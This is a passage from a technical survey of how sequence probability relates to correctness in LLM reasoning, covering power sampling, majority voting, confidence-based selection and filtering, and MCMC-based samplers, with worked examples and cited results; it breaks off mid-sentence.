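Length is one likely source of the second term. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) found that longer outputs on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K had both lower sequence probabilities and lower accuracy, probably because harder problems need longer solutions. Length cannot fully explain Zenn and Geiping's result, because averaging the scores over tokens barely changed their rank correlations across problems.

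### What sharpening does to accuracy

For the power distribution, the link between correlation and accuracy is exact. Write $p_\alpha(y) = p(y)^\alpha / Z_\alpha$ for the probability of solution $y$ to a fixed prompt, where $Z_\alpha$ makes the probabilities sum to one. As $\alpha$ rises, each of these probabilities changes at the rate

$$\frac{d p_\alpha(y)}{d\alpha} = p_\alpha(y)\big(\log p(y) - \mathbb{E}_{p_\alpha}[\log p]\big).$$

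Solutions with a higher score than the current average become more likely, and those with a lower score become less likely. Multiplying by $c(y)$ and adding up over all solutions gives the change in expected correctness:

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_\alpha}[c] = \mathbb{E}_{p_\alpha}[c \log p] - \mathbb{E}_{p_\alpha}[c]\;\mathbb{E}_{p_\alpha}[\log p] = \mathrm{Cov}_{p_\alpha}(c, \log p).$$

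Zenn and Geiping note this identity, and Tomihari and Sato (2026) also prove it in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*. Every solution in the sum answers the same prompt, so the change in average accuracy over a dataset is the average of the within-prompt covariances. Sharpening moves probability only among solutions to the same problem, so the between-problem term drops out, however strong the correlation across problems is.

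Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, rewrite the covariance as $P(1-P)\,\delta$, where $P$ is the current share of correct solutions and $\delta$ is the average log-probability of correct solutions minus that of wrong ones. For a given $\delta$, sharpening therefore changes accuracy most on problems that the model solves about half the time.

In the four-sequence example, suppose the answer shared by ba and bb is correct. Then $P$ is 0.60 and $\delta$ is about −0.29 (−1.20 + 0.92, with each term rounded), so accuracy initially falls by 0.069 per unit of $\alpha$. The exact accuracy is 53% at $\alpha = 2$ and 39% at $\alpha = 4$.

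The gap can also change sign as $\alpha$ grows. Xiao and colleagues show that it changes at a rate equal to the variance of the correct solutions' log-probabilities minus that of the wrong ones. In the earlier example, wrong candidates scored lower on average than correct ones (0 against 1) but had twice the standard deviation (2 against 1). If these scores are log-probabilities, the gap is 1 at $\alpha = 1$ and falls by 3 for each unit increase in $\alpha$. Accuracy rises from 50% to 54% at $\alpha = 1.33$, then falls to 38% at $\alpha = 2$. A positive correlation among ordinary samples therefore does not guarantee that strong sharpening will help. In the limit of large $\alpha$, only the most probable correct solution and the most probable wrong one matter, and a modest sample may contain neither.

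Xiao and colleagues found such differences between problems when they tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 20 MATH500 problems with $\alpha$ set to 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. One problem needed $\alpha = 16$ for its best accuracy, while another reached 100% at $\alpha = 2$. The best single value for all the problems was 2, but its accuracy was 13 percentage points lower than that from choosing the best value for each problem. Part of this gap is due to chance, because the highest of five noisy accuracies tends to overstate the true accuracy.

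The identity gives the total gain from sharpening as the covariance integrated over all exponents from 1 to $\alpha$. Zenn and Geiping measured their near-zero within-prompt correlations at a temperature of 0.25, which had already removed many improbable solutions. Their result suggests that further sharpening would bring little, but it does not rule out a benefit from the initial sharpening. This reading is approximate because low-temperature sampling differs from sampling the power distribution, and the average of rank correlations can differ in sign from the average of covariances.

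Tomihari and Sato's results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 show how much the starting distribution matters. They chose whichever of four solutions had the highest average log-probability per token.

| Sampling | Average accuracy | Accuracy of the most probable of four |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 50.8% | 68.0% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 68.3% | 75.6% |

On MATH500, choosing by probability gained 17 points with ordinary samples but only 7 with sharpened ones. This is also the dataset where Zenn and Geiping found a positive average correlation, so gains this large may not occur elsewhere. In a control experiment with a randomly initialised network, power sampling raised the average log-probability per token from −13.4 to −12.4, but accuracy stayed at zero. Because correctness did not vary, its covariance with log-probability was also zero.

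### Other measurements within a prompt

Taubenfeld and colleagues measured how often a confidence score ranks a correct answer above a wrong answer to the same question. They sampled 30 answers per question from nine Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models, with 2 to 123 billion parameters, on four reasoning benchmarks. The length-normalised probability ranked the correct answer higher in 59.0% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Asking the model whether its answer was true, and using the probability of a yes as the score, gave 62.3%.

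This result supports probability as an indicator of correctness more than Zenn and Geiping's does, and the weighting of questions may be one reason. A question with 15 correct and 15 wrong answers contributes 225 pairs, while one with 29 correct and one wrong contributes 29. Each question therefore counts in proportion to $P(1-P)$, as in the formula for sharpening, whereas Zenn and Geiping's averages give every prompt equal weight. Another possible reason is that two of the four benchmarks consist of mathematics problems, the kind of task on which Zenn and Geiping found a positive correlation.

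The two studies also differ in their results on voting. Weighting votes by length-normalised probability improved on plain voting by a relative 1.1% with five samples and 0.8% with ten, averaged over Taubenfeld and colleagues' models and datasets. They tuned the strength of the weighting on a held-out tenth of the data, and a weak enough setting makes the method equivalent to plain voting. Raw sequence probabilities have no such limit, so a solution whose log-probability is 5 higher gets about 148 times the weight, and a single solution can decide the vote. With a signal as weak as 59%, that would lose most of the benefit of voting.

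### Long reasoning

Zenn and Geiping also tried the Qwen3 models with thinking switched on. The outputs often reached the 3,072-token limit before the final answer, and accuracy fell on three of the six datasets. The paper's main results therefore concern fairly short solutions.

*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's uncertainty predicted a correct answer, using one greedy solution per problem. The models included two small reasoning models, Qwen3-0.6B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1. The paper reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. On GSM8K, an average confidence score reached 0.703 for the R1 model and 0.728 for Qwen3. A classifier trained on how uncertainty changed over the solution reached 0.786 for the R1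 model and 0.727 for Qwen3.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the average score reached 0.491, no better than chance, while the classifier reached 0.783. Averaging can evidently hide information that the token probabilities contain. However, the classifier needed correctness labels for training, and because there was only one solution per problem, it may have learned to recognise hard problems. Its best result after only 300 tokens was 0.801, which would fit that explanation.

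*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) examined ten long-reasoning models and found that shorter traces for the same question were more often correct. This should help the plain sequence score, which favours short solutions, but not the length-normalised score. The evidence is indirect because it concerns length, and it does not establish how total probability relates to correctness in long traces.

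### What a correlation cannot show

A correlation between probability and correctness does not show which features of a solution affect its score. In *Reasoning or Fluency?*, Kim and Kim (2026) shuffled the sentences of finished solutions before using probability-based scores to choose one of ten. For Qwen3-8B on MATH500, whose traces averaged about 22,000 characters, the chosen solutions were correct 95.6% of the time with or without shuffling. They conclude that such scores mainly measure fluency and familiar answer formats, not whether one step follows from another.

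The MATH500 result is weak support for this, because accuracy was so high that the selection method could make little difference. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, shuffling lowered Qwen's accuracy from 52.0% to 44.4%, so the order of the steps did seem to matter there. Also, if a score barely separates right from wrong solutions, scrambling the text can do little to make it worse at separating them.

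The way a study measures correctness can create a spurious correlation between probability and correctness. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) found that ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference text, favours short responses. Sequence probability also favours them, so the two scores can correlate even if neither tracks correctness. Benchmarks that check a final answer avoid this problem.

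An average ranking can also be a poor guide to individual cases. Ranard (2026), in *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text*, had models forecast the endings of 1,363 equations from recent papers, then measured how much each forecast raised the probability that a second model gave to the true ending. GPT-5.5 scored higher on average with high reasoning effort than with medium effort. With Qwen3-8B as the second model, however, the high-effort forecast beat the medium-effort one on fewer than half of the equations. This experiment scored reference text, not a model's own solutions.

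A positive covariance within a prompt guarantees that slightly sharpening the distribution makes a single random solution more likely to be correct, but it does not guarantee a better majority vote. Suppose the correct answer has two solutions with a probability of 0.20 each, one wrong answer has a single solution with a probability of 0.30, and thirty other wrong answers have a probability of 0.01 each.

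| Answer | Share at $\alpha = 1$ | Share at $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 46% |
| Main wrong answer | 30% | 52% |
| All other answers | 30% | 2% |

Sharpening makes a correct solution more likely, but it also makes a large vote return the wrong answer. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found this effect in practice in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, which compared votes over eight ordinary samples with votes over eight power samples at $\alpha = 4$, using three models and three benchmarks. Power sampling lowered the vote's accuracy in seven of the nine model-benchmark combinations, by as much as 18.5 percentage points.

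## Selection experiments: choosing among samples by the model's own scores

A majority vote does not look for the most probable solution. It estimates the total probability of each final answer, summed over every solution that reaches it. An independent sample ends in answer $z$ with probability $p(z \mid x)$, so the share of $N$ samples that do so,

$$\hat p(z \mid x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\text{answer}(y_i) = z],$$

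is an unbiased estimate of that probability. In the four-sequence example, a large vote therefore settles on the answer with a total probability of 0.60, not the one with 0.40.

### Plain voting

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency, a vote over sampled answers, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. With PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, greedy decoding solved 56.5% of GSM8K problems and a vote over 40 samples solved 74.4%. They also compared voting with beam search on a set of algebra questions, using the 20-billion-parameter UL2 model. Widening the beam from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy from 23.6% to 16.1%, while a vote over ten samples reached 25.3%.

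Weighting each vote by the solution's probability did not help. Length-normalised probabilities gave 74.1% on GSM8K, about the same as plain voting, because they hardly differed between solutions. Raw sequence probabilities gave only 59.9%. Probable solutions already appear more often among the samples, so this weighting counts their probability twice. For samples drawn at temperature 1, the expected weighted vote for $z$ is

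$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(y \mid x)\, \mathbb{1}[\text{answer}(y) = z]\big] = \sum_{y \,:\, \text{answer}(y) = z} p(y \mid x)^2,$$

which is proportional to the answer's share under the power distribution with $\alpha = 2$.

Plain voting still brings large gains with newer models. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (Qian and He, 2026) increased the number of votes from 2 to 32 and cut the error rate of Llama-3.1-8B on the MATH benchmark from 45.1% to 21.2%. The gains were smaller on recent competition problems.

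In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) measured how much better selection could improve on majority voting. They drew 16 samples from each of three open reasoning models on 150 competition questions. The majority vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one sample was right in 87.7%, so even a perfect selector could add only 9.3 percentage points. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the samples only 43% of the time.

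### Scores for a single solution

Most alternatives to the sequence score average a per-token quantity. The simplest is the length-normalised score, $\frac{1}{T} \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. It ignores how the model distributed the remaining probability at each position, and one doubtful step can have little effect on the average when the rest of a long response is predictable. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, found that this score tended to favour responses that never reached an answer, for example because they repeated themselves.

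They proposed self-certainty, which uses the whole next-token distribution. For a vocabulary of $M$ tokens,

$$S(y) = -\frac{1}{TM} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{v=1}^{M} \log\big(M \, p(v \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

Self-certainty is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's next-token distribution from a uniform one. It is zero if every token is equally likely and grows as the probabilities of some tokens approach zero. It does not depend on which token the model sampled. At the first token where a correct and an incorrect solution differ, both therefore get the same value, and only later tokens can give them different scores.

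The formula also gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, including the thousands that are never plausible. Entropy is a standard measure of the model's uncertainty.

| Next-token probabilities | Self-certainty | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.1 | 0.17 |
| about 0.50, about 0.50, 0.000001, 0.000001 | 5.9 | 0.69 |

Self-certainty is much higher for the toss-up between two tokens than for the near-certain choice, because the toss-up assigns lower probability to the other two tokens.

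Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, restrict the average to the $k$ most probable tokens. If $p_{t,j}$ is the $j$-th largest probability at position $t$, the token confidence is

$$C_t = -\frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_{t,j}.$$

If $k$ covers the whole vocabulary, averaging $C_t$ over the solution gives self-certainty plus a constant. In their code, Fu and colleagues request the 20 most probable tokens. They also average $C_t$ over sliding windows, typically of $w = 2{,}048$ tokens, to get a group confidence $\bar C_t = \frac{1}{w} \sum_{s=t-w+1}^{t} C_s$, and derive several scores for a complete solution.

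| Score | Formula | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | $\frac{1}{T} \sum_t C_t$ | Where in the solution confidence fell |
| Lowest group confidence | $\min_t \bar C_t$ | Everything outside the least confident window |
| Bottom-10% confidence | Mean of the lowest tenth of the $\bar C_t$ | The other nine tenths of the windows |
| Tail confidence | Mean of $C_t$ over the last 2,048 tokens | Early mistakes, unless they lower confidence at the end |

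All of these scores measure how decided the model is, and a model can be decided about a wrong step.

### Ranking and weighting the votes

Choosing a response by self-certainty alone is less accurate than voting. Kang and colleagues drew 64 samples per MATH problem from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Choosing the response with the highest self-certainty gave 56.7% accuracy, compared with about 48% for greedy decoding and 63.4% for plain voting.

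Kang and colleagues then combined the two by ranking the $N$ responses and giving the response at rank $r$ a weight of $(N - r + 1)^p$. Setting $p = 0$ gives plain voting, and a very large $p$ selects the top response. With 64 samples, the best setting was $p = 1.2$, which gives the top response 147 times the weight of the bottom one. It reached 64.1% accuracy, a gain of 0.7 points, but this gain may be overstated because they compared the values of $p$ on the test problems. At $p = 2$, accuracy fell to 60.0%.

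Taubenfeld and colleagues turn each confidence score $c_i$ into a weight with a softmax:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(c_i / \tau)}{\sum_j \exp(c_j / \tau)}.$$

Weighting votes by a score can reduce the number of samples needed. A hypothetical model that is right 60% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer needs 40 samples to reach 90% accuracy by plain voting, but fewer than ten if correct answers count double. Real scores separate right answers from wrong ones far less well. On average, voting with ten samples weighted by length-normalised probability matched plain voting with 14.6 samples. Weighting by the probability the model gave to its own answer being correct raised this to 18.6.

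The second figure means 46% fewer samples, yet the relative accuracy gain at ten samples was only 1.1%. Both numbers describe the same effect, because accuracy rises slowly once a vote has about ten samples, so plain voting needs many more to make up a small difference.

For newer models the benefit may be smaller still. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested seven weighting methods with eight models on five benchmarks, using eight samples per problem. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than plain voting after correction for multiple tests. Weighting seldom changed the answer, as the weighted and plain votes agreed in 98.5% of cases. When they disagreed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. If the plain vote was right in all the other disagreements, weighting raised accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points.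 Benchmarks of at most 500 problems are too small to detect such an effect reliably, so this result does not contradict Taubenfeld and colleagues, who used thousands of questions.

### Discarding unconfident solutions

Filtering can change the outcome more than weighting does. Suppose 30% of solutions reach the correct answer and 40% reach the same wrong one. Weighting reverses the result only if the correct solutions have an average weight more than a third higher than the wrong ones, and average confidence rarely differs that much. Now suppose a strict threshold keeps 20% of the correct solutions and 8% of the wrong ones. The correct answer then leads, with 6% of the original samples against 3.2% for the wrong answer.

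Fu and colleagues tested filtering with five open models of 8 to 120 billion parameters. They tested all five on four mathematics competitions, and three of them also on the GPQA-Diamond science questions. For each problem they generated 4,096 solutions, drew 512 of them for each vote, and averaged the results over 64 draws. After filtering, they weighted the remaining votes by confidence.

| Voting rule | Average accuracy over 23 model–benchmark pairs |
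|---|---|
| Plain vote | 83.0% |
| All solutions, weighted by average confidence | 83.0% |
| Top 10% by average confidence | 83.9% |
| Top 10% by lowest group confidence | 84.4% |
| Top 10% by tail confidence | 84.5% |
| Top 10% by confidence in the first tenth of the solution | 81.9% |

Weighting alone did not improve average accuracy, in line with Althoubi's result. Filtering by tail confidence raised the average by 1.5 points, but the effect varied widely. On the 2025 HMMT competition, it raised accuracy from 69.6% to 83.9% for an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1. On the 2025 AIME, another mathematics competition for school students, it lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 82.6% to 75.7%. Keeping the top 90% was safer but barely changed the average.

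Each competition has 30 problems, so a single problem is worth 3.3 points. The paper's best-known result is 99.9% on the 2025 AIME for GPT-OSS-120B. Plain voting scored 97.0%, a difference of less than one problem. Drawing 64 different sets of samples reduces the noise from sampling but not the uncertainty from having so few problems.

The benefit was also small for programs that operate websites. In the 2026 paper *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, the best version of the method with ten samples succeeded on 43.8% of one benchmark's tasks, compared with 43.2% for plain voting.

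### Do the gains survive at equal compute?

Fu and colleagues also use confidence to save computation while the model is still writing solutions. For each problem, the program completes 16 solutions and sets a threshold from their lowest group confidences. It abandons any later solution whose confidence in the current window falls below the threshold, and stops sampling once one answer has 95% of the weighted vote. With GPT-OSS-120B on the 2025 AIME, this method used 84.7% fewer tokens than a plain vote over 512 samples and was slightly more accurate.

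However, that plain vote always used all 512 samples. Results for Qwen3-32B on the 2024 AIME show how much of the saving came from each part of the method.

| Method | Tokens (millions) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vote, 512 samples | 200 | 84.8% |
| Mild threshold (top 90%), no early stop | 194 | 86.4% |
| Mild threshold, stop at consensus | 88 | 86.4% |
| Strict threshold (top 10%), no early stop | 140 | 89.5% |
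| Strict threshold, stop at consensus | 66 | 89.5% |

With the mild threshold, abandoning solutions saved 6 million tokens and stopping at consensus saved another 106 million. With the strict threshold, the savings were 60 million and 74 million. Plain voting doesn't need a confidence score to stop at consensus, so a fair comparison would let it stop there too.

The accuracy gain from filtering is harder to match by drawing more samples. By 512 samples, the model's most common answer is usually winning the vote, and further samples only make it more certain to win. Ma and Zhang found that after only 16 samples, another eight from the same model rarely agreed strongly enough on a different answer to overturn the vote. Filtering can change which answer wins, for better or worse.

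Obtaining the confidence score can itself take a lot of computation. Token probabilities require no extra computation because the model produces them as it generates the solution. Asking the model whether its answer is right adds about 20 prompt tokens and one output token if the software reuses its stored computation for the solution. A separate call that has to read every solution again takes much more computation. *VecCISC* (Petullo, George and colleagues, 2026) reduced the total token use of such a scheme by 47%, with equal or better accuracy, by removing near-duplicate and degenerate solutions before scoring.

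Not voting is sometimes better than voting. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, studied votes over five samples with small models. An ideal rule that voted only where it helped reached 109% to 174% of the accuracy of always voting, with 23% to 30% of the computation. Applying that rule requires the correct answers, but a usable version based on signals from a single greedy solution removed 36% to 79% of the computation.

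### When most samples agree on a wrong answer

More votes make the most common answer more likely to win, whether or not it is correct. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small models on the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions. Compared with a single sample, voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for a Qwen model and 65.7% for a Llama model. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

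These results are compatible because the possible gains are larger than the possible losses. On a question with four options, the correct answer can win with slightly more than 25% of the samples, so voting can raise accuracy by up to 75 points. A wrong answer can win only if the correct one has less than half of the samples, so voting can lower accuracy by at most 50 points. The largest loss Bahuguna observed was 47 points, and the largest gain was 70.

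Long reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong samples for the same problem give the same answer. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give answer $a$, this is

$$\sum_a \frac{n_a (n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

Qwen3 models can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning, so the two modes can be compared with identical parameters. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the chance that wrong answers agreed rose from 0.38 without reasoning to 0.51 with it. It rose in all ten combinations of two model sizes and five benchmarks, and the increase remained when Althoubi compared only problems on which both modes made at least two errors.

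Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct, from 36.9% to 13.6%. On MATH-500, voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors whether or not the models reasoned at length, so the greater agreement among wrong answers had no visible effect on the overall benefit of voting.

Confidence scores do little to filter out wrong answers that the model is sure of. Fu and colleagues attribute their losses from filtering to such cases. The largest loss came from keeping the top 10% of samples by average confidence, which lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score on HMMT from 92.9% to 80.3%. Althoubi used a linear model that combined six signals to predict whether a solution was correct. The probability of the final answer's tokens had a positive weight for Qwen3-8B without reasoning and a negative weight with reasoning. One explanation is that the reasoning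 has already fixed the answer, so the final tokens are nearly certain whether the answer is right or wrong. But overlap between the six signals can also turn a weight negative, so the result does not prove that confident answers were more often wrong.

### Proofs, programs and open text

Voting requires outputs that a program can count as equal, such as numbers or multiple-choice options. In a proof problem, the question already states the conclusion, so every finished attempt ends with the same statement, and voting on it can't separate sound arguments from flawed ones. Voting on the full texts also fails, because almost every text is unique.

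A score for individual solutions avoids this problem. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, Kang and colleagues found that choosing by self-certainty beat greedy decoding for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They also found that asking each model to pick the most consistent of its own responses did worse than greedy decoding for Llama but better for Qwen.

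Minimum Bayes risk selection, which Eikema and Aziz recommended for translation, keeps the idea of agreement but replaces equality with a degree of similarity. From a set of samples $Y$, it chooses

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y \in Y} \sum_{y' \in Y} w(y') \, u(y, y'),$$

where $u$ measures similarity and $w$ is the weight of each sample. When $u$ only checks whether the final answers match, the rule covers all the voting methods above: the weights are equal in plain voting, confidence scores in weighted voting, and zero for unconfident solutions in filtered voting. If $u$ is 1 only for identical texts, the rule returns the most frequent text, which is an estimate of the mode.

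A suitable $u$ is hard to find. For programs, it could be the share of inputs on which two programs produce the same output, which can be measured without knowing the correct output. Proofs have no equally simple measure. Two valid proofs may use different methods and share few words, while a valid proof and a copy with one wrong sign look almost identical. Selecting by similarity of wording therefore tends to favour the most common approach, even if that approach contains a mistake.

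Purohit, Narayanam and Pal (2026), in *From Tokens to Steps*, apply a rule of this kind to single reasoning steps. A small model proposes several versions of the next step, and a separate network turns each into a vector. The selection formula amounts to choosing the version $y$ with the largest sum of $\exp(\cos(y, y'))$ over all versions $y'$, where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity of their vectors. The system then checks the chosen step's lowest token log-probability and how strongly it draws on earlier text, and a larger model rewrites steps that fail.

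With Qwen2.5-Math models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the system solved 85.4% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 84.9% for majority voting with the larger model alone. A difference of half a percentage point on 500 problems could easily be due to chance, and the additional checks and rewriting make it impossible to tell how much the similarity rule contributed.

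## Sampling experiments: sharpening the distribution over whole solutions

Power sampling makes a model write its more probable solutions more often, whereas voting and selection work on solutions it has already written. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) introduced the method for reasoning and reported that models without reinforcement learning came close to the accuracy of models trained with it. In 2026 other groups made the method faster, and some questioned whether it works for the reason Karan and Du gave.

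### The power distribution and low temperature

The power distribution gives every complete solution a probability $\pi_\alpha(y \mid x)$ proportional to $p(y \mid x)^\alpha$, with $\alpha > 1$. At $\alpha = 4$, a solution that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. Low-temperature sampling with $\tau = 1/\alpha$ applies the same power, but to one next-token distribution at a time. Karan and Du show that the results differ by comparing the weights the two methods give to a candidate token $v$. Let $s$ be the text so far and $f$ a possible completion after $v$. The weights are

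$$\text{power distribution: } \sum_f p(v, f \mid s)^\alpha, \qquad \text{low temperature: } \Big(\sum_f p(v, f \mid s)\Big)^\alpha.$$

The power distribution sums powers over all futures. Low-temperature sampling takes the power of a sum, because a next-token probability is already a total over futures. Dividing the first weight by the second leaves

$$\zeta(v) = \sum_f p(f \mid s, v)^\alpha, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi_\alpha(v \mid s) \propto p(v \mid s)^\alpha \, \zeta(v).$$

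The two methods agree only if $\zeta$ is the same for every possible next token at every step. $\zeta$ equals 1 when a token has a single possible completion, and $k^{1-\alpha}$ when it has $k$ equally likely ones. At $\alpha = 4$, ten equally likely wordings of the rest of a solution therefore cut a token's weight by a factor of 1,000, even if all ten are correct.

The four-sequence example shows how far apart the methods can be.

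| Sequence | Model | Low temperature, $\tau = 0.25$ | Power distribution, $\alpha = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 40% | 16% | 61% |
| ba | 30% | 42% | 19% |
| bb | 30% | 42% | 19% |

Under the power distribution, a first token of $a$ has weight $0.4^4 = 0.0256$ and $b$ has weight $0.3^4 + 0.3^4 = 0.0162$, so $a$ comes first about 61% of the time. Under low-temperature sampling, $a$ has the same weight but $b$ has weight $0.6^4 = 0.1296$, so $b$ comes first about 84% of the time.

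If ba and bb reach the same answer, sharpening the distribution over whole solutions moves probability away from the majority answer. Low-temperature sampling raises that answer's probability from 60% to 84%, but only because the first token determines the answer in this example.

### Proposing and rejecting changes

Sampling from the power distribution directly would require a sum over all possible solutions, to make the probabilities add up to one. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method in statistics, avoids this because it only compares two solutions at a time. It starts from a solution $y$, proposes a changed version $y'$, and moves to it with probability

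$$A = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(y')^\alpha}{p(y)^\alpha} \cdot \frac{q(y \mid y')}{q(y' \mid y)}\right\},$$

where $q(y' \mid y)$ is the probability of proposing $y'$ from $y$. The second fraction corrects for solutions that come up often merely because the proposal method favours them. With enough repetitions, the current solution becomes a sample from the power distribution, wherever the process started.

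Karan and Du apply this while the solution is still growing:

1. Write the next block of 192 tokens by low-temperature sampling.
2. Pick a position at random anywhere in the text so far.
3. Keep everything before that position and regenerate the rest, up to the end of the current block.
4. Accept or reject the new version with probability $A$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 ten times, then go on to the next block.

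Suppose the current solution in the four-sequence example is ba and the random position is the first token. If low-temperature sampling then produces ab, the ratio is $(0.40/0.30)^4 \times 0.418/0.165 = 8$, so the algorithm always accepts the change. It accepts the reverse change, from ab to ba, only one time in eight. If the random position is the second token, the first token stays b and the result can only be ba or bb, which share an answer, so resampling can change the answer in this example only if it starts at the first token.

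Because the method regenerates text, it produces about $NT/(4B)$ times as many tokens as plain sampling, where $T$ is the solution's length in tokens, $B$ is the block size in tokens and $N$ is the number of repetitions per block. In Karan and Du's experiments, solutions to MATH500 problems averaged 679 tokens, which gives a factor of 8.84. With the same settings, a solution of 3,072 tokens would require 40 times as many tokens as plain sampling, so the method is poorly suited to long reasoning.

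### The gain over low temperature

Karan and Du compared their sampler with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning with a verifier that makes a solution more probable if it scores above the average of several solutions to the same problem. The table gives single-answer accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
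| Plain sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature (0.25) | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling ($\alpha = 4$) | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO, trained on MATH problems | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH500, power sampling beats plain sampling by 25.2 percentage points, but low-temperature sampling achieves 19.4 of those points without using extra tokens. The fairer comparison is with low-temperature sampling, which power sampling beats by 5.8 points while using about 8.8 times as many tokens.

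Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in another paper titled *Reasoning with Sampling*, ran the same sampler eight times and reproduced most of that gain. Their average scores were higher than with low-temperature sampling on MATH500 (73.1% versus 68.3%) and HumanEval (59.8% versus 55.8%), but the gain on GPQA Diamond disappeared (32.4% versus 33.1%).

The comparison with GRPO also needs care because the GRPO models trained only on mathematics, which may explain why power sampling beat them at programming. With the small model Phi-3.5-mini, power sampling led GRPO on HumanEval by 59.8 points, but GRPO had lowered that model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%. GRPO had also barely changed the model's accuracy on MATH500, which tests the kind of problem it trained on. Because the training run was so weak, the lead is little evidence of the sampler's quality. Karan and Du estimate that answering the test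 set by power sampling takes about as much generation as one pass of GRPO over a dataset of the same size. However, power sampling needs this extra generation for every new question, while GRPO needs it only once, during training.

### Does reinforcement learning mainly sharpen?

Karan and Du designed their method around a claim in earlier research that reinforcement learning mostly concentrates probability on solutions the original (base) model could already write. Supporters point out that base models often have a higher pass@N than their reinforcement-learned versions when $N$ is large. Karan and Du's data fit this pattern. GRPO's solutions to MATH500 problems clustered where the base model's likelihood was highest. The power samples' likelihoods were nearly as high but more spread out. Power sampling also had a higher pass@N than GRPO for every $N$ above 1.

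If reinforcement learning sharpens a model's distribution, sharpening it further should achieve little. Xiao and colleagues found this with power sampling, which raised MATH500 accuracy from 36.2% to 42.4% for the base model DeepSeek-Math-7B but only from 49.2% to 49.4% for the version trained with reinforcement learning.

Still, the two methods concentrate probability on different solutions. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, give the distribution that reinforcement learning aims for when it includes a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the base model:

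$$\pi^*(y) \propto p(y) \exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big).$$

If the reward $r$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, reinforcement learning raises the probability of every correct solution by the same factor, however improbable it was. The power distribution uses no information about correctness. If ba and bb are correct, reinforcement learning shifts weight from ab to both of them, while the power distribution shifts weight from them to ab. Similar accuracy on a benchmark therefore does not show that the methods do the same thing. All the experiments in this section used models with at most 9 billion parameters, so they can't settle the question for much larger models with far more reinforcement learning.

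### Faster samplers

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, do without proposals and rejections and estimate the missing factor $\zeta$ directly. They rewrite it as an average over completions that the model samples in the ordinary way:

$$\zeta(v) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim p(\cdot \mid s, v)}\big[p(f \mid s, v)^{\alpha - 1}\big].$$

Before choosing a continuation, the program takes the most probable candidates, samples several completions of each, called rollouts, and averages their likelihoods raised to the power $\alpha - 1$. Xiao and colleagues list settings of eight candidates with eight rollouts each. Dividing one estimate by a sum of others introduces a bias, which shrinks in proportion to $1/M$ for $M$ rollouts. A jackknife correction recomputes the result with each rollout left out in turn and reduces the bias to the order of $1/M^2$. Ji and colleagues report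 waiting times less than a tenth of those with Metropolis–Hastings. Because rollouts can run in parallel, the saving in total computation may be smaller.

*Power-SMC* (2026) uses sequential Monte Carlo, which extends many partial solutions, or particles, side by side. After each token, it multiplies a particle's weight by $p(v \mid s)^\alpha / q(v \mid s)$, where $q$ is the distribution that produced the token. If $q$ is low-temperature sampling with $\tau = 1/\alpha$, this factor becomes

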